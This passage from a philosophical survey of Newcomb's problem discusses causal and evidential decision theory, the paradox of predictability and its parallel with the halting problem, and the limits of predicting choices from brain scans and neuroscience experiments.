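This does not seem to be enough. In the first decision, raising her hand can be better only if H is more probable supposing she raises it than supposing she keeps it down. In the second, H must not be more probable supposing she raises it. Both requirements hold whatever credences she has when she acts. She must therefore let what happened in 1900 vary with her act in the first decision but not in the second, and growing more confident about what she will do does not explain why. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, and thinks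 the right choice need not depend on it. Elga considers letting the agent suppose acts differently in different decisions, but points out that this requires an account of how the method of supposing changes, especially for decisions that combine features of both.

Gallow's approach suggests rejecting Suppositional. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, he argues that a causal theorist should hold fixed everything that is causally independent of the choice, including later events. For example, if you decline a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, you would have won if you had bet, even though the chance of heads was only 50%. In Elga's decisions, the laws and the state of the world in 1900 are both independent of the agent's choice. Holding them fixed gives the two verdicts Elga wants: raising her hand is right if D is true, and keeping it down is $1,000 better whether or not H is true.

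The difficulty is that no possible world has D and H both true and her hand down. Gallow's 2022 paper *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* discusses how to say what would happen if someone acted differently without changing either the laws or the past. Such an account has to give up the ordinary assumption that supposing an act means considering possible worlds in which the agent performs it. Solomon's *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* describes the problem this creates. The reasoning behind two-boxing gives some probability to inconsistent combinations of act and state, and the agent cannot assign sensible values to them. FDT faces a similar problem when an agent using it considers what would follow if a fixed program returned a different output.

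Kment rejects Two-box and accepts Bet only with a qualification. He holds that the agent should hold fixed the facts her decision does not affect, and evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. This gives the same advice as EDT if she is certain that those facts determine her act, and the same advice as CDT if she is certain that they do not. If she is unsure, the value of each act is a weighted average of its EDT and CDT values. On this account, Suzie should take Bet 2, and an agent who is certain that Monday's facts determine Tuesday's act should take one box, even if the predictor sometimes errs.

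The qualification to Bet comes from an example in which an agent should deny a law she thinks is probably true. She is certain that exactly one of three messages is true:

| Message | Her credence |
|---|---|
| The law holds, and with yesterday's state implies that she denies it | 60% |
| The law holds, and with yesterday's state implies that she asserts it | 10% |
| The law does not hold, and her act is still open | 30% |

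She is 70% confident in the law. But if she asserts it, the message must be the second or third, with a one in four chance that it is the second. If she denies it, the message must be the first or third, with a one in three chance that it is the third. Kment therefore recommends denying the law.

Ahmed's objection to treating certainty as special also applies to Kment's theory. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the forecast is right and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. Suppose also that she first believes the past gives one of her acts a 99% chance, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. At each stage, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000 on Kment's theory. When she becomes certain that the past determines her act, the value of one-boxing jumps to $990,000 and that of two-boxing drops to $11,000.

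Kment answers that she should expect a jump. While she thinks both acts are open, assuming that one-boxing is compatible with the past gives her no information about the forecast. Once she is certain that the past determines her act, assuming that one-boxing is compatible with the past amounts to assuming that she will one-box, which makes the million very probable. This explains the jump, but it probably won't persuade anyone who doubts that the difference between a 99.99% chance and a determined act should matter so much.

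The jump also matters less for someone who is unsure whether the past determines her act, because Kment's weighted average changes smoothly with her credence that it does. If she is otherwise undecided and the forecast is 99% reliable either way, the average favours one-boxing once that credence exceeds about 0.2%. On Kment's theory, she should therefore two-box only if she is almost certain that the past does not determine her act.

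## Whether an agent can defeat a prediction of its own act

Anyone who hears a prediction of her next act can make it false by doing something else. She can do this even if the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does, because hearing the prediction may help cause her to do otherwise. Philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of predictability. It is the most direct logical argument against a perfect predictor of choices, but whether it applies to Newcomb's problem depends on what the agent can learn about the prediction before she acts.

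### The paradox of predictability

In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) imagine a deterministic world in which a predictor must forecast whether another system will choose 0 or 1. The predictor has perfect knowledge of the world's earlier state and unlimited computing power, and it must write down its forecast at a fixed time before the choice. Let A be the choice and P the written forecast.

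1. The forecast is correct only if P = A.
2. The other system sees the forecast before it chooses.
3. That system is a counterpredictive device, a person or machine that does the opposite of any prediction revealed to it, so A = not-P.
4. The forecast is therefore correct only if P = not-P, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies that equation.

A device that defeats predictions of its own act is easy to build. Takács describes one in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. It has a red bulb and a blue bulb. At 11:59 the predictor presses a red or blue button to record its prediction of which bulb will light at noon, and a simple circuit, which has no mind or free will, then lights the other one.

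Better information does not help the predictor write a correct prediction. Suppose it writes 0 whenever it cannot find a solution. It can work out that it will write 0 and that the device will then choose 1. But if it wrote 1 instead, the device would choose 0. The predictor can work out what the device will do as long as it does not have to announce the answer.

Michael Scriven started the modern debate in 1965 with a case in which nobody reveals the forecast. The agent has the same information and computing power as the predictor, works out the forecast herself, and does the opposite. David Lewis and J. S. Richardson replied that the outcome depends on how much time each side has to calculate. Rummens and Cuypers answer that a genuine prediction must come at a definite time before the act, which leaves the device time to respond. Their answer is convincing when someone reveals the forecast,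 because the device only has to reverse one digit. But the time available still matters for Scriven's agent, who has to repeat the predictor's whole calculation.

### Predictors inside and outside the world

Rummens and Cuypers explain the paradox by distinguishing an embedded predictor, which is part of the world it predicts, from an external predictor, which is outside it. In a deterministic world, the initial state and the laws fix both the embedded predictor's forecast, P, and the act, A. A correct forecast also requires that P = A, and the fixed values may not meet this condition. An external predictor's forecast is not an event in that world, so it can always match the act. For example, an external predictor could foresee that the embedded predictor will write 0 and that the device will choose 1.

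When the act depends on the forecast, a correct forecast P must satisfy P = f(P), where f describes how the predicted system responds to a forecast. Rummens and Cuypers expect such equations to have no solution in general, which seems too pessimistic. With two options there are only four possible rules of response: always choose 0, always choose 1, do what the forecast says, or do the opposite. Only the last makes a correct forecast impossible. With ten options, about 35% of the possible rules do so. These figures don't measure how often people follow each rule, but they show that revealing a forecast need not make it false. Rummens and Cuypers themselves give the example of someone who hears a prediction that he will help his neighbour fix a shed, sees no reason not to, and helps.

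Many forecasts have no noticeable effect on what they predict. Astronomers, for example, can ignore the gravitational pull of their own computers when they predict Jupiter's orbit. But a predictor who tells a contrary person what she will do has to account for how hearing the prediction will affect her.

### Competing explanations

Ismael (2019) argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that determinism does not imply that a perfect predictor could exist inside the world it predicts. Such a predictor would have to know the total state of the world at some time, which nothing inside the world can know. In Newtonian physics, even a complete list of past events determines the future only if combined with the fact that the list is complete, because an unlisted body could otherwise arrive and change the outcome.

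Under special relativity, an event can depend on anything from which light has had time to arrive. If a scanner examines an agent exactly a day before she chooses, her choice could in principle depend on events happening at the time of the scan up to about 26 billion kilometres away. No information about those events could have reached the laboratory when the scan took place.

This is a good reason to deny that anyone could be certain of the future, but it does not explain why the bulbs defeat their predictor. Someone who knows only the wiring can say what the circuit will do with any given input, without knowing the state of the solar system. Dorst raises a similar difficulty for explanations based on imprecise measurement in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. An engineer can build a device that works the same way despite small differences in its starting position. A predictor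 with slightly imprecise data should be able to foresee what this device will do, but it still fails if it has to reveal its forecast.

Ismael also has an explanation that covers this case. The prediction is one of the causes of the act, so the predictor cannot calculate the act without first knowing what it will predict. Someone else who watches the predictor press a button can easily say which bulb will light.

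Dorst defends an earlier proposal of Ismael's, based on the Humean view that laws of nature are patterns in everything that happens, including future events. If the predictor is going to meet a device that defeats it, the laws partly depend on events that have not happened yet, so the predictor cannot know the laws in advance. This might explain why an all-knowing predictor cannot exist alongside the device. But a predictor who knows only the device's wiring fails in the same way, and its failure does not depend on what laws of nature are.

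In *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, Garrett and Joaquin (2021) deny that the puzzle calls for any such theory. Suppose I tell you that I correctly predict you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow, and that hearing this will make you decide not to have them. This statement is incoherent, whether or not determinism is true and however much I know. Dorst grants that the situation is logically impossible but would still prefer an explanation, much as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true. Garrett and Joaquin's answer seems to be enough for Newcomb's problem. A predictor can know everything relevant about an agent, provided it doesn't have to tell her the forecast.

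### The parallel with the halting problem

Victor Gijsbers, whose argument Takács sets out in detail, traces the paradox to Alan Turing's theorem on the halting problem. Turing proved that no computer program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop on that input or run forever.

Suppose a program H could always answer correctly whether a given program would stop on a given input. A programmer could use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program as its input. D uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text, then runs for ever if H answers "stops" and stops if H answers "runs for ever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers about it, so H is wrong about at least one program.

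D is a counterpredictive device, and H's answer is the prediction it defeats. D contains a copy of H, so it can compute the answer without anyone revealing it. An external observer who predicts by following an algorithm will also fail if something in the world can run the same algorithm on the same data and then do the opposite of what was predicted. Gijsbers therefore concludes that the paradox requires neither a revealed forecast nor an embedded predictor.

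This is an objection to Rummens and Cuypers, whose external observer also calculates the act from the laws and the initial state. They hold that no device could defeat this observer, because the observer forecasts whatever the device will do, and to defeat the forecast the device would have to do the opposite of what it actually does. This argument assumes that the observer's calculation is correct, which Gijsbers denies. The observer escapes the objection only if nothing in the world can repeat its calculation.

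Takács reports that Rummens considers the halting problem too artificial for us to learn much about human agents from it. The parallel does have limits. The halting problem is unsolvable partly because programs can run for any length of time, whereas an agent in Newcomb's problem has a deadline. If she is a program, someone with a fast enough computer could run a copy until the deadline and see what it does.

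Turing's theorem shows that no single program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops or runs forever. For any one program, one of those answers is correct, and somebody may know which. Similarly, no predictor can be right about every possible agent in every situation, but it does not follow that there is an agent nobody could predict if the prediction were kept secret from it.

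### Opaque and transparent boxes

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns the forecast only after she has chosen, so her act cannot respond to it and the step from P to not-P fails. She may resolve to defy the predictor, but she does not know what it expects. If she takes both boxes because she guesses that it expected her to take one, a good scanner may have detected what led to that guess. The paradox therefore does not exclude a predictor that is always right about people choosing between these boxes.

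The box needs to hide its contents well. A million dollars in hundred-dollar bills weighs about 10 kilograms, so an agent who lifted the box could tell from its weight what the predictor had forecast.

Suppose the predictor tries to forecast an agent's actual choice and puts the million in the large box if and only if it predicts she will take only that box. If both boxes are transparent, she can see which forecast it made. She can then take both boxes if she sees the million, and only the large box if it is empty. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the large box, and she takes both and gets $1,001,000. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the large box empty, and she takes only that box and gets nothing. Either forecast is wrong, however good the scanner is.

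Her rule costs her $1,000 whenever the large box is empty, so someone who cared only about money would not follow it. It is still a possible rule, and a predictor who claims to be right about everyone has to account for people who follow it. The table below compares it with the other three rules she could adopt.

| If she sees the million | If the large box is empty | Forecast of her actual choice that would be correct | Does she leave the $1,000 on seeing the million? |
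|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes one box | One box | Yes |
| Takes both | Takes both | Two boxes | No |
| Takes one box | Takes both | Either | Yes |
| Takes both | Takes one box | Neither | No |

The agent in the third row raises a different problem, because either forecast of her act would come true. The predictor's accuracy therefore does not determine what is in the box, and she may leave with $1,000,000 or $1,000, depending on which forecast it makes.

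Both problems disappear if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the million, and fills the large box only if she would leave the $1,000. The last column then has exactly one answer for each rule. The contrary agent would take both boxes on seeing the million, so the predictor leaves the large box empty. She then takes only the empty box, as her rule requires. The forecast is still correct because it was about what she would do if the box were full. The transparent version that Yudkowsky and Soares use works this way, and the predictor in Bomb likewise forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

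This makes the predictor harder to test, because whenever it leaves the large box empty, its forecast is about a situation the agent never faces. Experimenters could deal with this by recording the forecasts and then filling the large box for a randomly chosen group of participants, regardless of the forecasts.

### Agents who calculate the forecast

An opaque box hides the forecast only from an agent who cannot work it out. Scriven's version of the paradox therefore returns if the agent knows the predictor's method and the data it used. Suppose a program has the predictor's code and a copy of its own code as it was when the predictor read it. The predictor takes an hour to reach its forecast, and the program then has two hours to choose. If its computer is as fast as the predictor's, the program can repeat the calculation in the first hour and then do the opposite of what was forecast, making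 the forecast wrong whatever it was.

The predictor cannot avoid this by running the program's whole deliberation, because that deliberation includes the predictor's own calculation, which would again include the program's deliberation, and so on. With a deadline of an hour, the predictor must stop and give an answer, which the program can find out.

If the program has only half an hour, it cannot finish repeating the calculation on the same computer, so the predictor may be right. Lewis and Richardson's point about computing time matters here because the agent can defeat the predictor only if it has time to learn the forecast before it chooses.

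Even an agent with enough time has no financial reason to defeat the prediction. Once the agent knows what is in the box, CDT and EDT both recommend two-boxing, as they do when the boxes are transparent. A predictor who knows that the agent follows either theory can therefore correctly predict two-boxing. To defeat the predictor in every case, the agent must be willing to take only that box even when it is empty.

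An agent who has calculated the forecast also no longer faces Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it. Neal requires the agent's own knowledge to leave the reliability of the prediction unchanged, but once she knows the forecast, she knows which act would make it correct and which would make it wrong. The possibility of such agents limits who a predictor can be right about, but it gives no reason to doubt a scanner that records thousands of facts about a person's brain without showing them to her.

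### Predicting one's own choice

Building on Donald MacKay's work from the 1960s, Takács argues that the paradox comes from an agent's inability to predict herself. Suppose Peter's brain works as deterministically as a computer, and he has a machine that calculates what he will decide. Reading the result on a monitor changes his brain, so the machine calculated his decision from a state he is no longer in. A new calculation will have the same problem as soon as he reads its result.

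Seeing a prediction changes Peter's brain, but it does not have to change his choice. If the monitor predicts that he will take $1,000 rather than $1, he can read this and still take the $1,000. A correct prediction P that Peter sees has to satisfy P = f(P), where f(P) is what he would choose after seeing P. It fails only if seeing it would lead him to choose differently. Takács has shown that Peter can defeat a prediction about himself if he wants to, but not that he can never make a correct one.

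Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn doubt self-prediction for a different reason, which would apply even to an agent with no wish to be contrary. According to *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman 1999), Levi holds that an agent cannot know what she will choose while she is still deliberating, because knowing it would end her deliberation. Spohn makes the stronger claim that she should not even assign probabilities to her options. Gaifman supports both claims with a principle of acyclicity, under which an agent's reasons for choosing an act may refer to the act but not to the fact that she is choosing it, unless she wants her choice to communicate something to others.

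Gaifman illustrates the principle with a loan. Clive asks his friend Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 interest. Cassandra, an expert with an excellent record, warns Eve not to lend the money but predicts that she will lend it anyway. Eve values full repayment with interest at 13, repayment without interest at 7, losing the money at −16, and refusing the loan at 0. Her own probabilities for the three outcomes of lending are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Cassandra's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Eve takes a weighted average of the two sets:

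| Weight Eve gives to Cassandra | Expected value of lending | Eve's better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.86 | Refuse |
| 0.7 | +0.36 | Lend |

At first Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8, so she should refuse to lend the money. But Cassandra has predicted that Eve will lend it, so refusing would show that Cassandra was wrong. Eve would then lower the weight to 0.7, and lending would look better. Lending would make the prediction come true, so the weight would go up again and refusing would look better. Gaifman's solution is for Eve to ignore the prediction about herself while she is deciding. She can follow an expert's advice, but she cannot also use her response to that advice as evidence of how good it is.

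This is plausible for Eve, whose choice would affect her reason for making it. But she may still have an opinion about what she will do. She might know that she nearly always lends money to friends, and think she will probably do so again, without treating this as a reason to lend.

James Joyce and Alan Hájek hold that agents can assign probabilities to their own acts. One worry is that an agent might then perform an act merely because she expected to. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, quotes Joyce's answer. Joyce agrees that this would be bad reasoning, but says that the probabilities of acts "wash out" when the agent calculates expected utility. They do, in the sense that she does not multiply the value of an act by her credence that she will perform it. But when a predictor has read her state, her credence about her act can affect her credence about the forecast.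 Joyce's own solution to Death in Damascus relies on this effect, because the agent values staying less as she becomes more confident that she will stay.

Askell proposes that deliberation limits prediction but does not exclude it, which is in one respect a weaker thesis than Levi's and Spohn's. If an agent is free to choose, even someone who knows everything about her and her situation cannot always predict her act, and this is so even if she does not choose at random. Askell's example is Bob, who faces a machine that predicts people with 99% accuracy. Bob sees the probability that the machine gives to an act, and he does the act if and only if that probability is below 50%. A forecast of 60% therefore leads him not to act, and a forecast of 40% leads him to act.

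This thesis is much easier to defend, because it concerns the limits on prediction that the paradox already establishes. It also covers predictions by other people, whereas Levi and Spohn were concerned with predictions by the agent herself. But the argument does not need the reference to freedom. A circuit could follow Bob's rule, and the machine can still predict Bob accurately if he does not see the result.

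Ismael explains why a person's relation to her own decision is nevertheless unusual. If someone asks a computer what answer it is about to display, any answer it displays will be correct. Similarly, when an agent decides to take one box, she cannot be wrong that this is what she has decided. Until then she may have evidence about how she will decide, including other people's predictions, but she can still decide against it. An outside predictor does not have the evidence of her decision until she makes it, but a scanner that reads her on Monday can predict the decision from its causes without her knowing it first.

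### Whether Newcomb's problem is well formed

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody can understand Newcomb's problem because a full description of the agent's circumstances would be infinitely long. The agent has to believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take in those circumstances. The circumstances must include this belief, because if she did not believe that the contents of the opaque box depended on a forecast, she should obviously take both boxes and there would be no puzzle. Spelling out the belief therefore requires describing the circumstances, and that description must include the belief again.

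An organiser can avoid this regress by naming a time and place. The forecast might concern what the agent will do at three o'clock on Tuesday in a particular room. The organiser can specify that event without listing the beliefs she will have at the time, including her beliefs about the forecast. A weather forecast for Tuesday likewise refers to Tuesday's weather without describing everything that will affect it.

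Maitzen and Wilson also restate the argument in terms of probabilities, without a predictor. To think that one-boxing would make the million likely, the agent must give one-boxing some probability above zero. But a rational agent will do that, they say, only if she already thinks that one-boxing would make the million likely. This shows that each opinion requires the other, but neither is impossible, because an undecided agent can hold both at once.

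Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, agrees that the problem is defective but thinks the regress is only a symptom. Slezak compares the problem to the Liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). In Slezak's formulation, the agent chooses the opposite of what the demon predicts, and the demon predicts what the agent chooses, so she chooses the opposite of what she chooses.

A counterpredictive device, which reads a forecast of its act and does the opposite, is not part of Newcomb's problem. The agent in that problem wants money and does not know the forecast. A two-boxer would be glad if the predictor had wrongly predicted that she would take one box, but she takes both whatever it predicted. If it predicted two boxes, the forecast is correct and there is no contradiction. The forecast can just as easily be correct for a one-boxer.

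Slezak also objects to treating an earlier brain state as the common cause of the forecast and the choice. Slezak holds that only the brain state at the moment of decision is relevant, and that the link between the choice and the box is inherently mysterious. That may be true of a supernatural demon, but a state-reading predictor examines an earlier state by definition. Slezak's own proposal to simulate the demon with EEG recordings relies on brain activity before the conscious decision, so it also seems to involve an earlier brain state as the common cause.

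J. L. Mackie claims that the situation intended in Newcomb's problem could not occur. Supporting this claim requires a reason to think that reliable prediction and real choice are incompatible. The paradox of predictability provides such a reason only if the agent learns the prediction and is willing to defy it. Burgess also defends Newcomb's problem as legitimate against Maitzen and Wilson, Slezak, and Graham Priest.

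Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor sets the probability of each forecast given each choice, and the agent sets the probabilities of her choices. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor sets the probability of each forecast, and the agent sets the probabilities of her choices independently of the forecast. Each game has a clear solution, but nobody can play both at once.

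The incompatibility is easy to check. If the agent's choice is statistically independent of the forecast, learning what she chose does not change the probability of either forecast. The predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and its accuracy for two-boxers then add up to 1:

P(predicted one | takes one) + P(predicted two | takes two) = P(predicted one) + P(predicted two) = 1

The predictor cannot be right more than half the time about both groups. The only exception is an agent who is certain to make one choice, because the predictor's accuracy given the other choice is then undefined. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the degree of accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox, since almost any accuracy above chance leads to the same conflict.

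The mathematics is correct, but few two-boxers need the second game, and Neal objects that it removes the predictor's skill. The two-boxers' argument requires only that the choice does not *cause* the forecast. Wolpert and Benford's models include only the choice and the forecast. Adding the agent's earlier brain state as a common cause of both allows the predictor to correctly predict 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, even though the agent's choice does not affect what is in the box.

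Wolpert and Benford deliberately avoid causal notions, and say that their solution would be the same if the algorithm made its "prediction" after the agent had chosen. A causal theorist cannot accept that, because if someone fills the box after seeing the agent's choice, the agent can cause the million to be there by taking one box, and CDT then recommends one-boxing.

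## How accurately a brain can be read

A predictor that keeps its forecast hidden can be right without contradiction, but it must still work out the forecast from a scan of a physical brain. The scan may miss details that affect the choice, and small errors in it may grow as the predictor calculates forward. Something the predictor did not know about may also influence the agent after the scan.

If small errors grow exponentially, a much more precise scan extends the forecast only a little. Suppose that small differences between two brain states double every second. Making the scan a thousand times more precise then extends the forecast by only about ten seconds, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand.

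How much the errors matter depends on the person. A philosopher who has defended two-boxing for thirty years will probably two-box whatever the exact state of her neurons beforehand, so small errors in reading that state are unlikely to change the prediction. For someone who is still torn between the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing, a small error could lead to the wrong prediction.

### What happens after the scan

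Neal denies that a brain state alone is enough for highly reliable prediction, because even a perfect scan leaves out whatever reaches the agent later. A participant's choice might depend on whether an old memory surfaces while she is thinking, or on whether her pencil lead breaks during a calculation. Although the memory is already in her brain when it is scanned, whatever triggers it may come from outside. To be right 9,999 times in 10,000, the predictor would have to know what is in the room where she deliberates, isolate the room from the outside world, and calculate how she and the room affect each other. Neal adds that perfect isolation may be impossible.

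A predictor that doesn't need to be infallible can ignore most of these difficulties. If it reads every brain perfectly but an unforeseen event reverses the choice of one participant in fifty, it is still right 98% of the time. Accuracy also depends on the interval between scan and choice. Gallow's evil genius, who scanned the agent several years ago, has missed far more events that could affect her choice than a predictor who scanned her on Monday for a choice on Tuesday.

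### Whether the predictor needs the exact quantum state

Quantum mechanics prevents a predictor from measuring the position and velocity of every molecule in a brain as precisely as it likes without disturbing any of them, though classical physics would allow it. According to the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can exactly copy an unknown quantum state.

The proof is short. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in a state written |0⟩, a state written |1⟩, or a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Suppose a machine turns |0⟩ into two copies of |0⟩, and |1⟩ into two copies of |1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, so the machine must turn the combination into

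α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

But two separate copies of the combination would be

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

These differ whenever α and β are both nonzero, so the machine fails on every such combination. The predictor cannot avoid this problem by measuring the qubit, because a measurement gives a single bit of information about α and β and destroys the rest.

The theorem therefore prevents a predictor from copying a brain exactly, but this is an obstacle only if the agent's choice depends on quantum-level detail. A laptop is also made of quantum matter, yet anyone can copy its memory, because its behaviour depends on large-scale features that can be measured without changing them. Neal points out that, for the same reason, a predictor could duplicate an artificial intelligence running on a standard digital computer.

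In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson considers it an open scientific question whether the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer", a set of large-scale features that encode everything relevant to memory and thought and that behave like an ordinary digital computation. Quantum events would affect this layer only as random noise with known odds.

A reading of a brain's present state might not be enough to predict what the brain will do next. In a simple model, a neuron fires when its combined inputs pass a threshold, so a tiny disturbance can make a neuron fire if it is already close to that threshold. A single photon might alter the paths of a few molecules near one of the channels that let sodium into the neuron, and the resulting signal might spread to other neurons. These channels open and close in a way that looks random. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist, told the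 philosopher Mark Balaguer that nobody knows how much of the randomness comes from quantum effects and how much from ordinary molecular jostling. Another neuroscientist, Haim Sompolinsky, doubts that such fluctuations play any role in thought, but accepts that present knowledge does not rule it out.

How long this amplification takes is also unknown, and it matters for prediction. If a molecular event takes a day to change someone's decision, a predictor that scans her brain an hour before she decides can ignore it.

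The opposing view is that molecular noise mostly averages out and a coarser description is enough. Aaronson accepts this as a legitimate conjecture. The smallest details relevant to thought may be many orders of magnitude larger than those a measurement would disturb, and tiny robots could then record everything that matters without harming the brain. Other critics think brains are hard to predict for so many ordinary reasons that there is no need to bring in quantum mechanics. Aaronson replies that people can always imagine future technology overcoming a practical difficulty, but not a law of physics.

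Neal's view falls between these. He thinks it is probably possible in principle to measure and simulate a brain well enough to produce someone very like the participant, but he expects that for some participants the simulated person would have a significant chance of choosing differently from the participant.

Newcomb's problem requires much less than Aaronson's question, which is whether human choices could escape even a forecast that only gives odds. A predictor of Newcomb choices has to answer only one yes-or-no question, and it can sometimes be wrong. If nine participants in ten have settled views that it reads correctly, and the tenth could go either way, it is right about 95% of the time.

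It can also do without certainty about any particular person. Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a blog post from 2005, considers an agent who will one-box with probability p. A predictor who knows p can put the million in the box with the same probability. The agent's expected payoff is then

$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p)

which is highest when p is 1. The usual argument for one-boxing therefore survives even if quantum events make her choice genuinely random. The predictor's accuracy suffers, however. If p is 0.8, it is right 68% of the time, whereas always forecasting the likelier act would make it right 80% of the time.

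A commenter on the post objected that the predictor has to forecast only which boxes she takes, which might involve only a small part of her brain. Aaronson answered that she could base her choice on any memory or feeling she liked. In his example, someone remembers a disagreeable counsellor at summer camp, counts the letters in a few words connected with him, and takes one box because the total is odd. To be right about everyone, a predictor must be able to predict such a person too. But few people who want a million dollars decide this way, and a predictor can get those few wrong and still be right about most participants.

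### Predicting simple choices from brain activity

Neuroscientists have known since the 1960s that some brain activity precedes voluntary movement. As Maoz, Mudrik and colleagues describe in *On Reporting the Onset of the Intention to Move*, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered this by recording electrical activity from the scalp (EEG), lining up tens of recordings at the moment a movement began, and averaging them. They found a slow change in voltage that started about a second before the movement, and called it the readiness potential.

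In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported that the readiness potential began before the moment when people said they first intended to move. This result became famous in debates about free will, but it did not show that anyone could predict a movement. Libet's method started from movements that had occurred, so it could not measure how often the same signal appeared without a movement following.

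Later experiments tried to predict individual choices. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) put 14 people in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The participants pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it, and reported when they had decided. The researchers could use the scans to predict which button a person would press with about 60% accuracy, up to ten seconds before the reported decision.

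Electrodes inside the brain give a faster and more detailed signal. Itzhak Fried and colleagues (2011) recorded 1,019 neurons in 12 epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The patients moved a finger whenever they chose. Using 256 neurons from an area involved in planning movement, the researchers could detect an approaching decision with more than 80% accuracy 0.7 seconds before the patient reported it. This predicted when the patient would act, but the neurons also carried some information about which hand the patient would use. According to *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions*, the neurons on the opposite side of the brain from the chosen hand increased their firing more.

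Uri Maoz and colleagues (2012) predicted choices before they were made. Epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes played a game in which they raised one hand after a five-second countdown and won money if it differed from the hand their opponent raised, so they had a reason to be unpredictable. In two patients, their system predicted the hand half a second before the signal to move, with 68% accuracy. An improved version, applied to recordings from seven patients, was right 83% of the time, and 92% of the time if it could skip the 30% of trials where it was least confident.

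All these choices were nearly meaningless, but one fMRI study looked at choices that people had reasons for making. The Journal's *Scientists have almost found a way to predict our decisions* describes the study, by Alec Smith and three other economists. They scanned people looking at pictures of 100 snacks, then asked them to choose one snack from each of 50 pairs. The researchers fitted a model to 48 of a person's choices and used it to predict the other two from the scans. The predictions were right 68.2% of the time overall, and were significantly better than guessing for more than half of the participants.

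| Experiment | What the researchers predicted | When the brain activity occurred | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and colleagues | Left or right button | Up to 10 seconds before the reported decision | About 60% | 50% |
| Fried and colleagues | Whether a decision to move was close | 0.7 seconds before the reported decision | Over 80% | 50% |
| Maoz and colleagues, 2012 | Left or right hand | 0.5 seconds before the signal to move | 68% | 50% |
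| Smith and colleagues | Which of two snacks | Before the person saw the pair | 68.2% | 50% |

These figures are less impressive when compared with a much simpler method. Aaronson wrote a program that asked people to type the letters G and H in any order and guessed the next letter from the patterns in what they had already typed. It was regularly right about 70% of the time. Soon and colleagues argued that repeated patterns could not explain their own result, because they had left long delays between trials. Even so, Aaronson suggests comparing brain scans with a program that sees only the earlier button presses. Such a program would not help in Newcomb's problem, because each participant chooses only once.

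Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* that activity across the cortex predicted, several seconds ahead, when mice would act. Knowing when someone will reach for the boxes is of little help to a Newcomb predictor unless it also knows which boxes she will take.

### What the early signal means

In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues challenged the assumption that the readiness potential shows a decision already under way. They suggested that when a person has no reason to move now rather than a moment later, her brain activity drifts up and down at random, and she moves when it crosses a threshold. Averaging recordings aligned to the start of the movement would then produce a smooth rise, even though she had not yet decided to move when the rise began.

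The same effect occurs with river levels. If someone averages the water levels over the week before each flood, the average will climb steadily towards the flood. But at the start of each of those weeks the river might easily have fallen again, and the average leaves out all the weeks in which it did. Researchers still disagree about how much of the readiness potential can be explained by random drift.

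If Schurger and colleagues are right, the signal can still help a predictor, because a high level is more likely to cross the threshold. But the predictor is then reading the signal's current level, which may be little help in predicting what the person will do later.

An experiment by Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) tested whether people could still cancel a movement after a readiness potential had appeared. Participants tried to press a button with their foot while a light was green. A computer monitored their EEG and, when it detected a readiness potential, turned the light red to tell them not to press. Participants could often cancel the movement if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement was due to begin, but not if it turned red later. The red light revealed the computer's forecast, and participants used it to make the forecast false,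 whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem does not see the forecast before choosing.

The finding most relevant to Newcomb's problem comes from Maoz (2019), in which participants chose between two charities. In some trials the choice could decide which charity received $1,000, while in others both would receive the same amount whatever the participant chose. The usual readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference but was absent before the ones that mattered. Deciding whether to give up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem is also a choice that matters, so a detector might find no readiness potential before it.

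### Slezak's EEG predictor

The accuracies in these experiments are easily above the 50.05% threshold at which EDT and CDT start to differ, but other features keep the experiments from being Newcomb problems. The button-pressers had no reason to prefer one side, and nobody's reward depended on the scanner's forecast. Most of the predictions also came too late for the person to think afterwards. The snack study did scan people before they knew which pair they would face, but its model had to be trained on dozens of other choices by the same person. A Newcomb predictor forecasts only one choice per participant, so it would have to be trained on other people's brains.

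In Slezak's proposal, an EEG machine detects the agent's decision just before she is aware of it, and the predictor immediately fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. This fits Slezak's view that only the brain state at the moment of decision is relevant.

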